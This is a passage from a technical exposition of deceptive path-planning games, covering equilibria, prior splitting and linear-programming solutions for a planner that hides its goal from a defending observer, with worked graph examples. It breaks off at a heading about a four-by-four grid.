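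which is the new progress on that edge. Added up over a whole route to goal 1, the new progress equals the distance from the start to goal 1, however long the route is. On the second graph, a planner could walk from the start to A, back to the start and then along the direct road to goal 1. This route is 9 units long. The expected placements at goal 1 are 1 on the way to A, 0 on the way back and 4 on the direct road, because the planner has already been within 4 units of the goal. The total is 5, the same as for going direct.

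A goal-1 planner can't lower its cost by visiting goal 2 on the way. When it reaches goal 2, the observer learns its goal, and the full remaining distance to goal 1 is added to its cost. That distance is at least c, the closest the planner has been to goal 1, so its total cost is at least the distance from the start to goal 1.

With this rule, the observer can't force the goal-1 type to do worse than it would under full information, but it never lets that type do better. The observer needs to know only the map, how close the planner has come to goal 1 so far, and that goal 1 is at least as likely as goal 2. It doesn't have to calculate a belief or know the planner's strategy.

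The observer may not need to randomize. Suppose a milestone halfway along the road to A splits it into two edges of length 1. The milestone is 5 units from goal 1 by way of A, so it is no closer than the start. The observer then assigns probability 1 to goal 2 on the first edge and to goal 1 on the second. Each type still loses an average of 1 on the way to A. The observer is now predictable, but the planner can't exploit this, because the goal-1 type still loses 5 on every route that avoids the decoy and the goal-2 type still can't get below 5.

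### The less likely type's route

The goal-2 type pays for every unit that the observer does not put at goal 1. Against the rule, the cost of a route to goal 2 is therefore

(length of the route) − (distance from the start to goal 1) + (closest approach to goal 1 on the route).

The planner loses 1 for each unit of extra length and gains 1 for each unit closer to goal 1, so a detour towards goal 1 is worthwhile only if it brings the planner closer by more than it lengthens the route.

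Rostobaya and colleagues search for the best route among paths that never visit the same node twice, because the goal-2 type gains nothing from loops. On a small graph there is an easier way. Let n be the node where the planner comes closest to goal 1. The shortest route through n runs straight from the start to n and then straight to goal 2. If d stands for shortest distance, the lowest cost is the smallest value, over all nodes n, of

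d(start, n) + d(n, goal 1) + d(n, goal 2) − d(start, goal 1).

The last term is the same for every n, so the planner should head for the node with the smallest total distance to the start and both goals. On the second graph:

| Node | From the start | To goal 1 | To goal 2 | Total | Total minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| **A** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| **Goal 1** | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
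| **Goal 2** | 5.5 | 8 | 0 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

Going via A has the smallest total, 5, so the goal-2 type takes that route. Its total would be 8 if it visited the decoy first.

This calculation also shows when hiding the goal gains nothing. If the road from the start to A had length 3 instead of 2, the total for A would be 11, while the total for the start would still be 10.5. The goal-2 type's best route would be its direct road, and since the goal-1 type can't gain from hiding either, the planner should go straight to its goal. The observer would respond to a planner heading for A by putting the units at goal 1 with probability 1/3. A goal-1 planner's total would then still be 5 and a goal-2 planner's would be 6, so neither would gain by heading for A.

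### The three phases of the route

The goal-1 type now has to choose its routes so that the observer's rule is a best response. To do this, it travels part of the way along the goal-2 type's route, which Rostobaya and colleagues divide into three phases according to the placements the rule produces:

- In phase I, the observer puts everything at goal 1. This lasts as long as the route is also a shortest path to goal 1.
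- Phase II begins with the first edge on which the observer might choose goal 2, and ends with the last edge on which it might choose goal 1.
- In phase III, the observer puts everything at goal 2, because the planner gets no closer to goal 1 than it has already been.

Phase II can include edges on which the observer is certain to choose a particular goal. On the road with the milestone, for example, the observer chooses goal 2 for the first unit and goal 1 for the second.

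Joining the first two graphs gives a route with all three phases. We add a road of length 3 leading to the second graph's old start, which we call B. The goal-2 type travels from the new start through B and A to goal 2.

| Phase | Stretch | Length | Probability of placing at goal 1 | Who travels it | Belief in goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Start to B | 3 | 1 | Both types | 0.6 |
| **II** | B to A | 2 | 1/2 | The goal-2 type always, the goal-1 type with probability 2/3 | 0.5 |
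| **III** | A to goal 2 | 4 | 0 | Only the goal-2 type | 0 |

The goal-1 type leaves the goal-2 type's route at A with probability 2/3 and at B with probability 1/3, and then takes the shortest path to goal 1. As soon as it leaves, the observer assigns probability 1 to goal 1.

The goal-1 type loses 8, the distance from the start to goal 1. The goal-2 type loses nothing on the first road, 1 on the way to A and 4 on the last edge, for a total of 5. The average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, compared with 8.2 under full information. The shared road accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 difference and the mixed detour for 0.2.

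Some phases may be missing. The graph with the fork has only phases I and III, so the goal-1 type has only one place to leave and doesn't need to randomize. The second graph has only phases II and III, so the goal-1 type makes its random choice at the start. If the goal-2 type's best route never brings it closer to goal 1 than it was at the start, there is only phase III.

If goal 2 lies on the shortest path to goal 1, there may be only phase I. Suppose goal 2 is 3 units from the start and goal 1 is another 4 units along the same road. The observer puts the first 3 units of defence at goal 1, so a planner bound for goal 2 meets no defence. A planner bound for goal 1 passes through goal 2 and faces 7 units of defence. The average is 4.2, compared with 5.4 under full information.

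### The mixing ratio

Write b(1) and b(2) for the prior probabilities of the two goals, with b(1) at least as large as b(2). The goal-1 type stays on the goal-2 type's route until the end of phase II with probability

b(2) / b(1),

and otherwise leaves at the end of phase I. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of staying is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The overall probability that the planner is bound for goal 1 and stays is then b(1) × b(2)/b(1) = b(2), which equals the probability that it is bound for goal 2. The observer's belief in phase II is therefore exactly 1/2. As long as goal 1 remains the likelier goal, a different prior changes this ratio but not the routes.

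Equation 15 of Rostobaya and colleagues gives this ratio correctly, but the sentence that introduces it swaps the two probabilities. With the swapped values, a goal-1 planner on the second graph would go via A only 1/3 of the time. The observer's belief at A would be 1/3 instead of 1/2, so the observer would put the first 2 units at goal 2, and the average cost would be 5.2, no better than announcing the goal. Their grid example, which has the same prior, agrees with the equation and uses 2/3 for the longer stay.

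The planner can make the random choice before setting out or at the end of phase I. A theorem by Harold Kuhn shows that the two methods are equivalent when a player remembers everything it has seen, as both players do here. The only requirement is that the observer can't find out the result before it sees the planner turn.

### Why neither side can improve

Rostobaya and colleagues leave out several steps of their proof, but the main argument is short. Against the observer's rule, the goal-1 type has a loss equal to its distance from the start on both of its routes, and no other route gives it a smaller loss. The goal-2 type takes the available route with the smallest loss, so neither type can gain by changing its plan.

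The observer can't gain either, because its placements match its beliefs. In phase I, it considers goal 1 at least as likely as goal 2 and puts everything there. In phase II, its belief is 1/2, so any placement is optimal, including the probabilities the rule requires. In phase III, it knows the planner is heading for goal 2.

These beliefs are correct only if the observer notices when the goal-1 type leaves the shared route, which it always does. At the end of phase I, the goal-2 type's next edge isn't on any shortest path to goal 1, so a planner that takes a shortest path to goal 1 has to use a different edge. The same is true at the end of phase II, because no later edge of the goal-2 type's route brings the planner closer to goal 1 than it has already been.

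The order of the phases also matters. The goal-2 type never leaves its own route, so while the planner stays on that route, the observer's belief in goal 1 can fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and then to 0, but it can't rise. The planner therefore couldn't justify an observer that was undecided at first and later became convinced of goal 1. Treating everything between the first and last uncertain placements as phase II avoids this problem, because a belief of 1/2 justifies every placement in between.

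The result is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the rule specifies how the observer responds to any move that neither type would make. Other equilibria may exist, but they all have the same average cost because the game is zero-sum.

### What the proof requires

Bayesian games in general need not have a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The construction shows that this game has one for every graph, pair of goals and starting point, as long as the planner can reach both goals from every node. The argument depends on several features of the game:

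- **Only the planner has a secret.** Both sides can work out the observer's belief from the route, so the planner always knows what the observer thinks. If the observer also had a secret that affected its reading of the route, the planner would have to form beliefs about the observer's beliefs.
- **The observer can't affect the planner's movement.** This is why it can treat each edge separately. If it could block a road, it might choose a placement that was worse now in order to limit the planner later.
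- **The observer has to place every unit immediately and permanently.** The planner's route determines how many units there are, and the observer decides only which goal gets them. If it could save units, it could wait until the routes separated and waste none of them, and sharing a road would gain the planner nothing.
- **There are only two goals.** A unit that doesn't go to goal 1 has to go to goal 2. With a third goal, the observer would also have to divide these units between the other two, and the rule doesn't determine how.
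- **Moves have certain results.** Suppose an attempt to cross an edge takes 1 unit of travel and succeeds half the time, and the goal is on the other side. The expected distance is 2. A successful first attempt would bring the planner 2 units closer for 1 unit of travel, and the rule would give a probability of 2.

Rostobaya and colleagues say the last two features are simplifications they are working to remove. Pan and colleagues study a game in which the defender holds the secret, and they allow random moves and any number of candidate goals. They use a linear program instead of constructing a solution by hand.

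The game with changing road costs lacks the first two features, since each side can have a secret and the observer's actions change the planner's best route. Rostobaya and colleagues solve it approximately, starting with a smaller game in which each side has only a few strategies. They solve this game, calculate each side's best response in the full game, and add those responses to the available strategies. They repeat these steps until neither side can gain more than a chosen small amount by changing its strategy.

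## Choosing the prior and measuring what hiding is worth

On the second graph, a planner with a prior of 0.6 for goal 1 lowered its average cost from 5.2 to 5.0 by hiding its goal. That graph has direct roads of length 5 to goal 1 and 5.5 to goal 2, and a junction A that is 2 from the start and 4 from each goal. The size of the saving depends on the prior, which both sides have known so far. Changing the prior shows when hiding the goal is worthwhile, and what happens when one side has the wrong prior or neither side knows it.

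### The value of information

Rostobaya and colleagues express the saving as a share of the full-information value:

value of information = (full-information value − planner's expected cost) / full-information value.

If both sides play optimally, the planner's expected cost is the value of the game. The second graph then gives (5.2 − 5.0)/5.2, or about 4%. The graph with the fork, where both types had to share the first road, gives (7 − 5.8)/7, or about 17%.

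The formula also works for strategies that are not optimal, and the result is negative when the planner would have done better to announce its goal. For example, if only the goal-1 type goes via A and the observer knows this, the average cost is 5.8 and the value of information is about −12%.

In the game of Pan and colleagues, the player with the secret maximizes its payoff and the payoffs are mostly negative, so they reverse the subtraction and divide by the absolute value of the full-information figure. On their four-by-four grid the full-information value is

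0.2 × (−19) + 0.8 × (−21) = −20.6,

and the value of the game is −16.68. The gap is 3.92, or 19%.

Such percentages are hard to compare between games because they depend on where zero is set. If we added 25 to every outcome in Pan and colleagues' game, nobody would play differently and the gap would still be 3.92, but the full-information value would become 4.4 and the value of information would rise from 19% to 89%. The percentage means more in the allocation game, where zero stands for no defence at the real goal, but even there the gap is worth reporting as well.

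### The value at every prior

Let b be the prior probability of goal 1 on the second graph. The full-information value is

5b + 5.5(1 − b) = 5.5 − 0.5b.

If b is at least 1/2, goal 1 is the more likely goal, and the solution at b = 0.6 still holds, except that the mixing probability changes. Both types have a loss of 5, so the value is 5.0.

If b is below 1/2, the goals swap roles and the observer tracks progress towards goal 2. The road to A takes the planner from 5.5 units away from goal 2 to 4 units away, which is 1.5 units of progress on a road of length 2. The observer therefore puts those 2 units at goal 2 with probability 3/4. A goal-2 planner pays 5.5 whether it goes direct or via A. A goal-1 planner pays 2 × 1/4 + 4 = 4.5 via A, which beats its direct road. The value is

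4.5b + 5.5(1 − b) = 5.5 − b.

| Prior for goal 1 | Full-information value | Value of the game | Saving | How the planner moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | Direct to goal 2 |
| 0.25 | 5.375 | 5.25 | 0.125 | Goal-1 type via A; goal-2 type via A with probability 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.0 | 0.25 | Both types via A |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | Goal-2 type via A; goal-1 type via A with probability 2/3 |
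| 0.75 | 5.125 | 5.0 | 0.125 | Goal-2 type via A; goal-1 type via A with probability 1/3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | Direct to goal 1 |

Only the less likely type saves anything by hiding, and it saves 0.5 whenever it occurs, so the expected saving is always 0.5 times the smaller of the two priors. This saving is largest when the two types are equally likely and zero when one type is certain.

At even odds the planner doesn't need to randomize. Both types go via A, so the observer's belief stays at even odds. The observer still has to randomize. Both types stay on the road to A as long as the observer puts the first 2 units at goal 1 with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. The average cost is 5.0 throughout that range, but the probability the observer chooses determines how the two types share the saving. The goal-1 type gets all of it at 1/4, and the goal-2 type gets all of it at 1/2.

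The same pattern holds on every graph in the allocation game. The less likely type's best route runs through the node with the smallest total distance to the start and both goals. Compared with going direct, that route saves it

d(start, goal 1) + d(start, goal 2) − (smallest total).

Swapping the goals doesn't change this expression, so the gap between the full-information value and the value of the game is always this amount times the smaller prior. The smallest total is also the length of the shortest road network that connects the start and both goals. Hiding has value exactly when this network is shorter than two separate direct roads combined. The difference is 10.5 − 10 = 0.5 on the second graph and 14 − 11 = 3 on the graph with the fork.

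This helps explain what Rostobaya and colleagues found when they scattered obstacles over 20-by-20 grids, keeping the start, the goals and a 0.6 prior fixed. They tested densities from 0 to 40%, with 200 maps at each. As the obstacles became denser, the average value of information fell, but it varied more between maps. Some obstacles force the two routes to split early, so they share little path, while others keep the routes together for longer.

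### Splitting the prior

The solution at a prior of 0.6 used a technique that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed in the 1960s for repeated games with incomplete information. In these games, chance picks one of several payoff tables and only one player learns which. The two then play the same game repeatedly, and each sees the other's actions. The informed player can profit from its knowledge only by acting on it, but doing so reveals that knowledge to the other player.

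The non-revealing value is the value, as a function of the prior, of the game in which the informed player ignores its secret. Aumann and Maschler showed that the value of the real game is the concavification of this function, meaning the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) restate this result in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* and partly extend it to other kinds of long-run payoff.

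The informed player reaches this value by splitting. It can replace the prior with any set of beliefs that average back to it. To produce a certain belief with probability λ, each type sends the corresponding signal with probability

λ × (that belief in the type) / (prior of the type).

On the second graph, the planner splits the observer's prior of 0.6 on goal 1 into a belief of 1, with probability 0.2, and a belief of 0.5, with probability 0.8. These average to the prior, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The observer's belief becomes 0.5 when the planner goes via A, so the goal-1 type goes via A with probability 0.8 × 0.5/0.6 = 2/3 and the goal-2 type with probability 0.8 × 0.5/0.4 = 1, as in the equilibrium.

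To see why the planner should choose these two beliefs, we can plot cost against belief. If both types go via A, the average cost is

4 + 2 × (the larger of b and 1 − b).

This curve is V-shaped, with a minimum of 5.0 at even odds, and rises to 6 at both ends. At the ends themselves, the planner has nothing to hide and can take a direct road, so its cost drops to 5.5 at b = 0 and 5 at b = 1. If the planner splits the prior, its cost is the weighted average of the costs at the resulting beliefs. On the plot, this average is directly above the prior, on the straight line between the points for those beliefs.

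The best value the planner can achieve by splitting is therefore the lower convex envelope of the plot, the largest convex function that is nowhere above the V or the two end points. It falls in a straight line from 5.5 at b = 0 to 5.0 at b = 1/2, then stays at 5.0 until b = 1, which matches the values 5.5 − b and 5.0 found above.

The envelope is convex here and concave in Aumann and Maschler's theorem because our planner minimizes a cost, whereas their informed player maximizes a payoff. The same reversal applies to a rule in *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (Cardaliaguet, Rainer and colleagues, 2013), under which the informed player should reveal nothing if the non-revealing value is concave and everything if it is convex. Our planner should instead reveal nothing if that value is convex and everything if it is concave.

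On the graph with the fork, the pooling cost is 4 + 3 × (the larger of b and 1 − b). This curve is convex and equals the full-information cost of 7 at both ends, so the planner gains nothing by splitting the belief before the fork. The plot also shows why hiding gains nothing on the second graph if the road to A has length 3 instead of 2. Pooling then costs at least 5.5, even when the two goals are equally likely, while announcing the goal at those odds costs 5.25. The envelope is therefore the straight line between the two full-information costs.

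With two goals, the planner never needs to split a belief into more than two beliefs, because every point on the envelope lies on the curve or on a line segment between two points of the curve. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) uses the general version of this fact for games of continuous movement, where at each decision the informed player needs to randomize over at most as many actions as there are types.

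Castellon Koltun and colleagues show that the informed player in their repeated game needs to reveal information only once, at the beginning. Payoffs in that game depend only on the long run, so the player would gain nothing by revealing the same information later. In travel, however, every unit of defence counts, and a planner that splits the observer's belief too early loses the benefit of any road the types could have shared.

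### The observer's side of the plot

Each observer strategy is a straight line on the same plot. If the goal-1 type loses at least x against a strategy and the goal-2 type loses at least y, the strategy guarantees the observer an average of bx + (1 − b)y at every prior b.

The observer's rule for when goal 1 is likelier gives both types a cost of 5, which is a flat line at 5.0. Its rule for when goal 2 is likelier gives them costs of 4.5 and 5.5, which is the line 5.5 − b. Together, the two lines form the envelope. The planner can lower its cost to the envelope by splitting, and the observer can prevent anything lower, so the envelope is the value of the game. *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (2013) uses the same kind of line in repeated games to show that the informed player can't get more than the concavification.

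### When the prior is wrong

The lines also show what an observer loses by misjudging the prior. Its rule depends only on which goal is more likely, so an observer that believes 0.9 when the truth is 0.6 still follows the right strategy. It loses only when it is wrong about which goal is more likely, because it is then on the wrong line.

If the observer wrongly thinks goal 1 is likelier, it gets 5.0 instead of 5.5 − b. If it wrongly thinks goal 1 is less likely, it gets 5.5 − b instead of 5.0. Either way it loses |b − 1/2|. This loss is small when the true prior b is near 1/2, which is also where the mistake is easiest to make. At b = 0.45 the observer loses 0.05. At b = 0.1 it loses 0.4, but an observer with any evidence should rarely make the mistake there.

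The planner needs a more accurate prior, because its mixing probability depends on the ratio of the two priors. If the prior really is 0.6, its mixture guarantees an average of at most 5.0 against any observer, including one that holds strange beliefs or ignores the route completely. But the guarantee covers only the average over both types:

| Where the observer puts the first 2 units when it sees a move to A | Goal-1 type pays | Goal-2 type pays | Average |
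|---|---|---|---|
| **Always goal 1** | 5.67 | 4 | 5.0 |
| **Half and half** | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| **Always goal 2** | 4.33 | 6 | 5.0 |

A planner that already knows it is going to goal 2 may incur a cost of 6, compared with 5.5 on the direct road. The guarantee is useful to someone who plans before the goal is known, or who runs many missions and cares about the total cost.

If the planner mixes for a prior of 0.6 but the true prior is b, an observer that knows b and the mixture can exploit the error. The planner's average cost is then 6 − 5b/3 if b is below 0.6 and 4 + 5b/3 if it is above.

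| True prior for goal 1 | Value of the game | Cost with the mixture for 0.6 | Cost of announcing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.1 | 5.33 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.17 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.17 | 5.15 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.33 | 5.1 |

Against such an observer, the mixture beats an open approach only if the true prior is between about 0.43 and 0.69. Outside that range, a planner that has misjudged the odds would do better not to hide at all, partly because hiding can save so little on this graph. If the observer makes the same mistake and follows its rule, each type's cost is still 5, so the planner loses nothing by the mistake.

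### When the planner chooses its goal

The prior sometimes has an obvious source, such as a record of past attacks. In other cases the planner picks its own goal, so the prior is part of its strategy. The planner should then choose the prior that minimizes the value of the game.

On the second graph, the value falls to 5.0 at b = 0.5 and stays there up to b = 1. A planner that is free to choose its goal therefore gains nothing from hiding it, because it can take the direct road to goal 1 every time and do just as well. When a coin toss sets the goal, hiding it is worth 0.25.

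On the graph with the fork, by contrast, the value is 4 + 3 × (the larger of b and 1 − b), which is lowest at even odds. The planner loses 5.5 on average if it chooses the goal by a coin toss, compared with 7 if it always chooses the same goal.

Some goals can also be worth more than others. Suppose that on the second graph, the planner gains 0.75 more from reaching goal 2 than from reaching goal 1, and the observer loses the same amount. Subtracting 0.75(1 − b) from the value gives 4.75 − 0.25b up to b = 1/2 and 4.25 + 0.75b above it. The planner now does best at b = 1/2, where the value is 4.625. The value would be 4.75 if the planner always went to goal 2 and 5 if it always went to goal 1.

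A coin toss is the best choice for any bonus between 0 and 1. If the bonus is more than 1, the planner should always go to goal 2. Within the range, the observer responds to a larger bonus by guarding goal 2 more. With a bonus of 0.75, the observer puts the first 2 units at goal 1 with probability 5/16 when the planner heads for A. A goal-1 planner then has an expected loss of 2 × 5/16 + 4 = 4.625. A goal-2 planner has an expected loss of 2 × 11/16 + 4 = 5.375 before the bonus, and subtracting 0.75 also gives 4.625. Because the two goals are equally good for the planner, it has no reason to abandon the coin toss.

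### When there is no prior

An observer may have no basis for a prior and no reason to think the planner chose its goal strategically. In *The Eater and the Mover Game*, Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues (2023) studied an observer that uses no prior.

The game takes place on an open grid with two goals, each stocked with bananas. The planner (the Mover) takes one step at a time up, down, left or right, and collects whatever is left at its real goal when it arrives. The observer (the Eater) sees each step and then eats one banana from either goal or half a banana from each. The planner wants as little as possible eaten at its real goal. The observer maximizes the smaller of two totals, the amount it would eat at goal 1 if goal 1 were real and the amount it would eat at goal 2 if goal 2 were real.

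Every step changes the planner's distance to each of the two goals by 1. A step is ambiguous if both distances change in the same direction, and explicit if one shrinks while the other grows. In equilibrium, the planner takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous steps first.

The observer responds to an explicit step by eating from the goal the planner moved towards. After an ambiguous step, it adds the bananas already eaten at each goal to the planner's remaining distance to that goal. It then eats from the goal with the lower sum, or half from each if the sums are equal. This brings the two sums closer together, since only the smaller one matters to the observer.

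For example, suppose the planner starts 5 steps from goal 1 and 7 steps from goal 2, and can take 4 ambiguous steps on the way to either.

1. The sums are 5 and 7, so the observer eats from goal 1 after each of the first two steps. The planner gets closer to both goals, and the sums become 5 and 5.
2. After the next two steps, it eats half a banana from each goal each time. It has now eaten 3 from goal 1 and 1 from goal 2.
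3. The planner needs 1 more step to reach goal 1 or 3 more to reach goal 2. These steps are explicit, and the observer eats from the right goal every time.

The total at the real goal is 4 in both cases. Compared with full information, the planner saves 1 banana if its real goal is goal 1 and 3 if it is goal 2. Rostobaya and colleagues interpret these savings as the value of information. They measure it separately for each goal because averaging the savings would require a prior.

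The guarantee of 4 is also the minimum value of the allocation game on the same grid. The value of that game is 7 − 6b for b ≤ 1/2 and 3 + 2b for b > 1/2, so the minimum is at b = 1/2. An observer preparing for the worst case must do as well as it can against the least favourable prior, which is the one a planner would pick if it could choose its goal. On the second graph, the same reasoning gives a guarantee of 5.0.

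Exaggeration gains the planner nothing in this game. A step towards the decoy makes the observer waste a banana there and can save the planner at most one banana on later ambiguous steps. But it also adds an explicit step towards the real goal, which lets the observer eat another banana there. In one of the paper's examples, the observer ate 4 bananas at the real goal when the planner made its ambiguous steps first, 5 when it took a shortest path with the steps in a different order, and 6 when it approached the decoy first.

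Rostobaya and colleagues attribute the failure of exaggeration to the observer's worst-case objective, but the open grid is probably part of the reason too. On an open grid, the node with the smallest total distance to the start and both goals always lies on a shortest path to each goal. A planner can therefore hide its goal for as long as hiding is useful without walking any farther, whether or not the observer has a prior. The second graph has no such node. An observer that maximizes its worst case on that graph can put the first 2 units at each goal with probability 1/2, and a planner bound for goal 2 still does better on the longer route via A. The finding that the planner should always take a shortest path therefore doesn't hold for graphs in general.

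Preparing for the worst case can also be expensive for the observer. The paper compares the equilibrium observer with one that eats half from each goal after every ambiguous step. From one starting point, against the same planner, the results are:

| | Goal 1 is real | Goal 2 is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium observer eats** | 3 | 6 |
| **Half-and-half observer eats** | 1.5 | 7 |

The equilibrium observer has a better worst case than the half-and-half observer, 3 against 1.5. But if goal 2 is real with probability above 0.6, the half-and-half observer eats more on average. An observer with even a rough idea of the odds may therefore do better by using that knowledge. Rostobaya and colleagues named probabilistic knowledge of the goal as a possible extension, and later added it in their allocation game.

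## Computing equilibria with linear programs

The construction by hand requires two goals, deterministic moves and an observer that can't affect the route, but linear programming requires none of these. Linear programming worked against an observer with a fixed inference formula because the formula set the penalty for every move in advance. In the game, those penalties depend on the planner's own strategy, so the linear program needs different unknowns.

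### Why beliefs get in the way

Working backwards from the last move, a natural way to solve a game with several moves, fails here. The observer's best response at the last move depends on its belief, which depends on how each type behaved earlier, and those earlier strategies have not been computed yet. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe this as a coupling between belief and strategy.

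Guessing a strategy and repeatedly improving it may never converge. On the second graph, with direct roads of 5 and 5.5 and a junction A, every pure plan was unstable, so a planner and an observer who kept responding to each other would cycle through the same strategies.

Another option is to solve the rest of the game for every belief the observer might hold, and then work backwards with those values. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) develops this approach, called dynamic programming, for a general class of games in which either side may have private information. The result at each node is a function of the observer's belief, which takes one probability to describe when there are two goals and nine when there are ten.

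The observer's belief cancels out of the average cost, so we don't need to compute it. In the equilibrium on the second graph, the observer sees the planner go to A with probability 0.8 and then believes in goal 1 with probability 1/2. That edge is 2 units long, so it adds 0.8 × 2 × 1/2 = 0.8 to the average cost. The 1/2 comes from Bayes' rule, which divides 0.4, the probability that the planner is bound for goal 1 and goes to A, by 0.8. Averaging multiplies by 0.8 again, so we can write the cost directly as 2 × 0.4. We can therefore compute the costs from the joint probabilities of types and histories alone, and the costs are linear in these probabilities.

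### The four-node example as a program

Let x1A be the probability that the planner is bound for goal 1 and goes via A, and x1D the probability that it is bound for goal 1 and goes direct. Define x2A and x2D in the same way for goal 2. Leaving out routes that double back or visit the decoy, which the equilibrium never uses, the program is to minimize

5 x1D + 5.5 x2D + 4(x1A + x2A) + L

subject to

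- L ≥ 2 x1A and L ≥ 2 x2A
- x1A + x1D = 0.6 and x2A + x2D = 0.4
- no x below zero.

The first three terms correspond to the stretches where the observer knows the goal and places every unit correctly. L is the planner's expected loss on the edge to A. The observer can collect 2 x1A on average by guarding goal 1 there, or 2 x2A by guarding goal 2, so L must be at least the larger of the two.

The solution is x1A = 0.4, x1D = 0.2, x2A = 0.4 and x2D = 0, with L = 0.8. The cost is 1.0 + 0 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 5.0, as before. Dividing by the priors gives the strategy, in which the goal-1 type goes via A with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and the goal-2 type always goes via A.

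The same calculation also gives the observer's strategy. Each constraint in a linear program has a dual value, the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint tightens. Suppose we tighten the first constraint to L ≥ 2 x1A + 0.02. The planner's best reply is to move 0.01 of probability from x1A to x1D, which worsens the optimum by 0.01, so the dual value is 0.01/0.02 = 1/2. The other L constraint also has a dual value of 1/2. These two values are the probabilities with which the observer picks each goal.

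Every linear program has a dual program that computes these prices directly. Here, let q be the probability that the observer guards goal 1 on the edge to A, and let V1 and V2 be the losses it can guarantee to impose on the two types. The dual is to maximize

0.6 V1 + 0.4 V2

subject to V1 ≤ 5, V1 ≤ 4 + 2q, V2 ≤ 5.5 and V2 ≤ 4 + 2(1 − q), with q between 0 and 1. The answer is q = 1/2 and V1 = V2 = 5. No belief appears in this program, and neither does the planner's strategy. The observer only has to consider each type's best reply.

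With only one random choice, the program would also be linear in ordinary probabilities, because the prior of 0.6 is a constant. The change of variables matters once there is a second choice. Suppose a goal-1 planner goes to A with probability p and then stays on another shared road with probability r. The cost now includes 0.6pr, which a linear program can't contain because it is a product of two unknowns. If y is instead the joint probability that the planner has goal 1 and makes both choices, the program needs only the linear constraint y ≤ x1A, and its solution gives r = y/x1A.

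A third goal, which the rule based on progress couldn't handle, takes a few more variables and one more constraint on L. Put goal 3 at the end of a direct road of length 6, and also 4 units from A. With priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the solution is:

| | Prior | Direct road | Joint probability of this goal and A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal 1** | 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 |
| **Goal 2** | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5 |
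| **Goal 3** | 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 4 |

The average is 4.8, compared with 5.35 under full information. On the edge to A, the observer guards goal 1 or goal 2 with probability 1/2 each and never guards goal 3. The rarest type gains most because the observer guards against the other two.

### The program on a game tree

Pan and colleagues give the general version. In their game, the defender knows which asset is real and the traveller doesn't, and both move at the same time. A history h lists every position, move and placement so far. After h, the traveller picks a move u, the defender picks an asset v for its next unit, and the traveller reaches a node s, which may depend on chance. The history then becomes (h, u, v, s).

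The defender's program has two kinds of variable. The first, z(i, h, v), is the joint probability that asset i is real, that the defender's choices and chance produce h, and that the defender then picks v. The second, ℓ(h), is the payoff the defender can guarantee from h onwards, multiplied by the probability of reaching h. Both probabilities are calculated as if the traveller were certain to make the moves in h.

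The program maximizes ℓ at the start of the game, subject to two sets of constraints:

- **Flow.** At the start, the z(i, h, v) for each asset i add up over v to the prior of i. At a later history (h, u, v, s), they add up to z(i, h, v) times the probability that move u leads to node s.
- **Value.** For every history h and every move u open to the traveller, ℓ(h) is at most the sum of z(i, h, v) × (the defender's reward at this step), over all i and v, plus the sum of ℓ(h, u, v, s) over all v and s.

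The flow constraints pass probability down the tree, which replaces the explicit use of Bayes' rule. Each move has its own value constraint because the traveller will pick the move that is worst for the defender. L served the same purpose in the four-node program, but with the inequality reversed because the informed player there was minimizing a cost.

Dividing z(i, h, v) by its total over all v recovers the strategy, which is the probability that a defender of asset i chooses v after h. If the total is zero, a defender of asset i never reaches h, and Pan and colleagues fill in equal probabilities. The traveller's belief in asset i after h is the total for i divided by the sum of the totals for all assets.

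The traveller's strategy comes from the dual. Its variables are η(h, u), the probability that the traveller makes all its moves in h and then u, and q(i, h), an upper bound on what a defender of asset i can still gain from h onwards, weighted by the probability of the traveller's moves. The dual minimizes the prior-weighted sum of q(i, start) over all assets. The η(h, u) have their own flow constraints, starting from a total of 1. For every asset i and every placement v, q(i, h) must be at least the reward from v plus the expected q(i, ·) of the histories that follow. The prior appears only in the objective, and the traveller never has to predict how its own belief will change.

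The two programs have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming, so neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This also proves that an equilibrium exists for any number of assets and for moves with random results. It requires that the traveller's own moves and their results give no evidence about the real asset, which is partly why Pan and colleagues hide the running score.

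Both programs optimize from the start of the game, so their strategies can be suboptimal in positions that optimal play never reaches. If the traveller blunders, the defender may already be guaranteed more than the value of the game, and the program need not find the defender's best reply from there. Pan and colleagues' definition of equilibrium covers only histories that occur with positive probability. The informed player can fix this weakness by solving a new program from the current belief after each step. Li and colleagues describe this procedure as a way to save memory, because the player has to remember only the belief and the stage, not a plan for every history.

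The uninformed player can't safely do the same, because its belief is correct only if the other side really follows the predicted strategy. In Li and colleagues' method, it instead keeps a list, called the regret, of how much it can still guarantee against each type. It updates this list from the informed player's actions, without needing to know the strategy behind them. In the four-node game, the observer starts with guarantees of 5 and 5, and after seeing the planner go to A it needs 4 and 4 from the rest of the route.

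### The four-by-four grid

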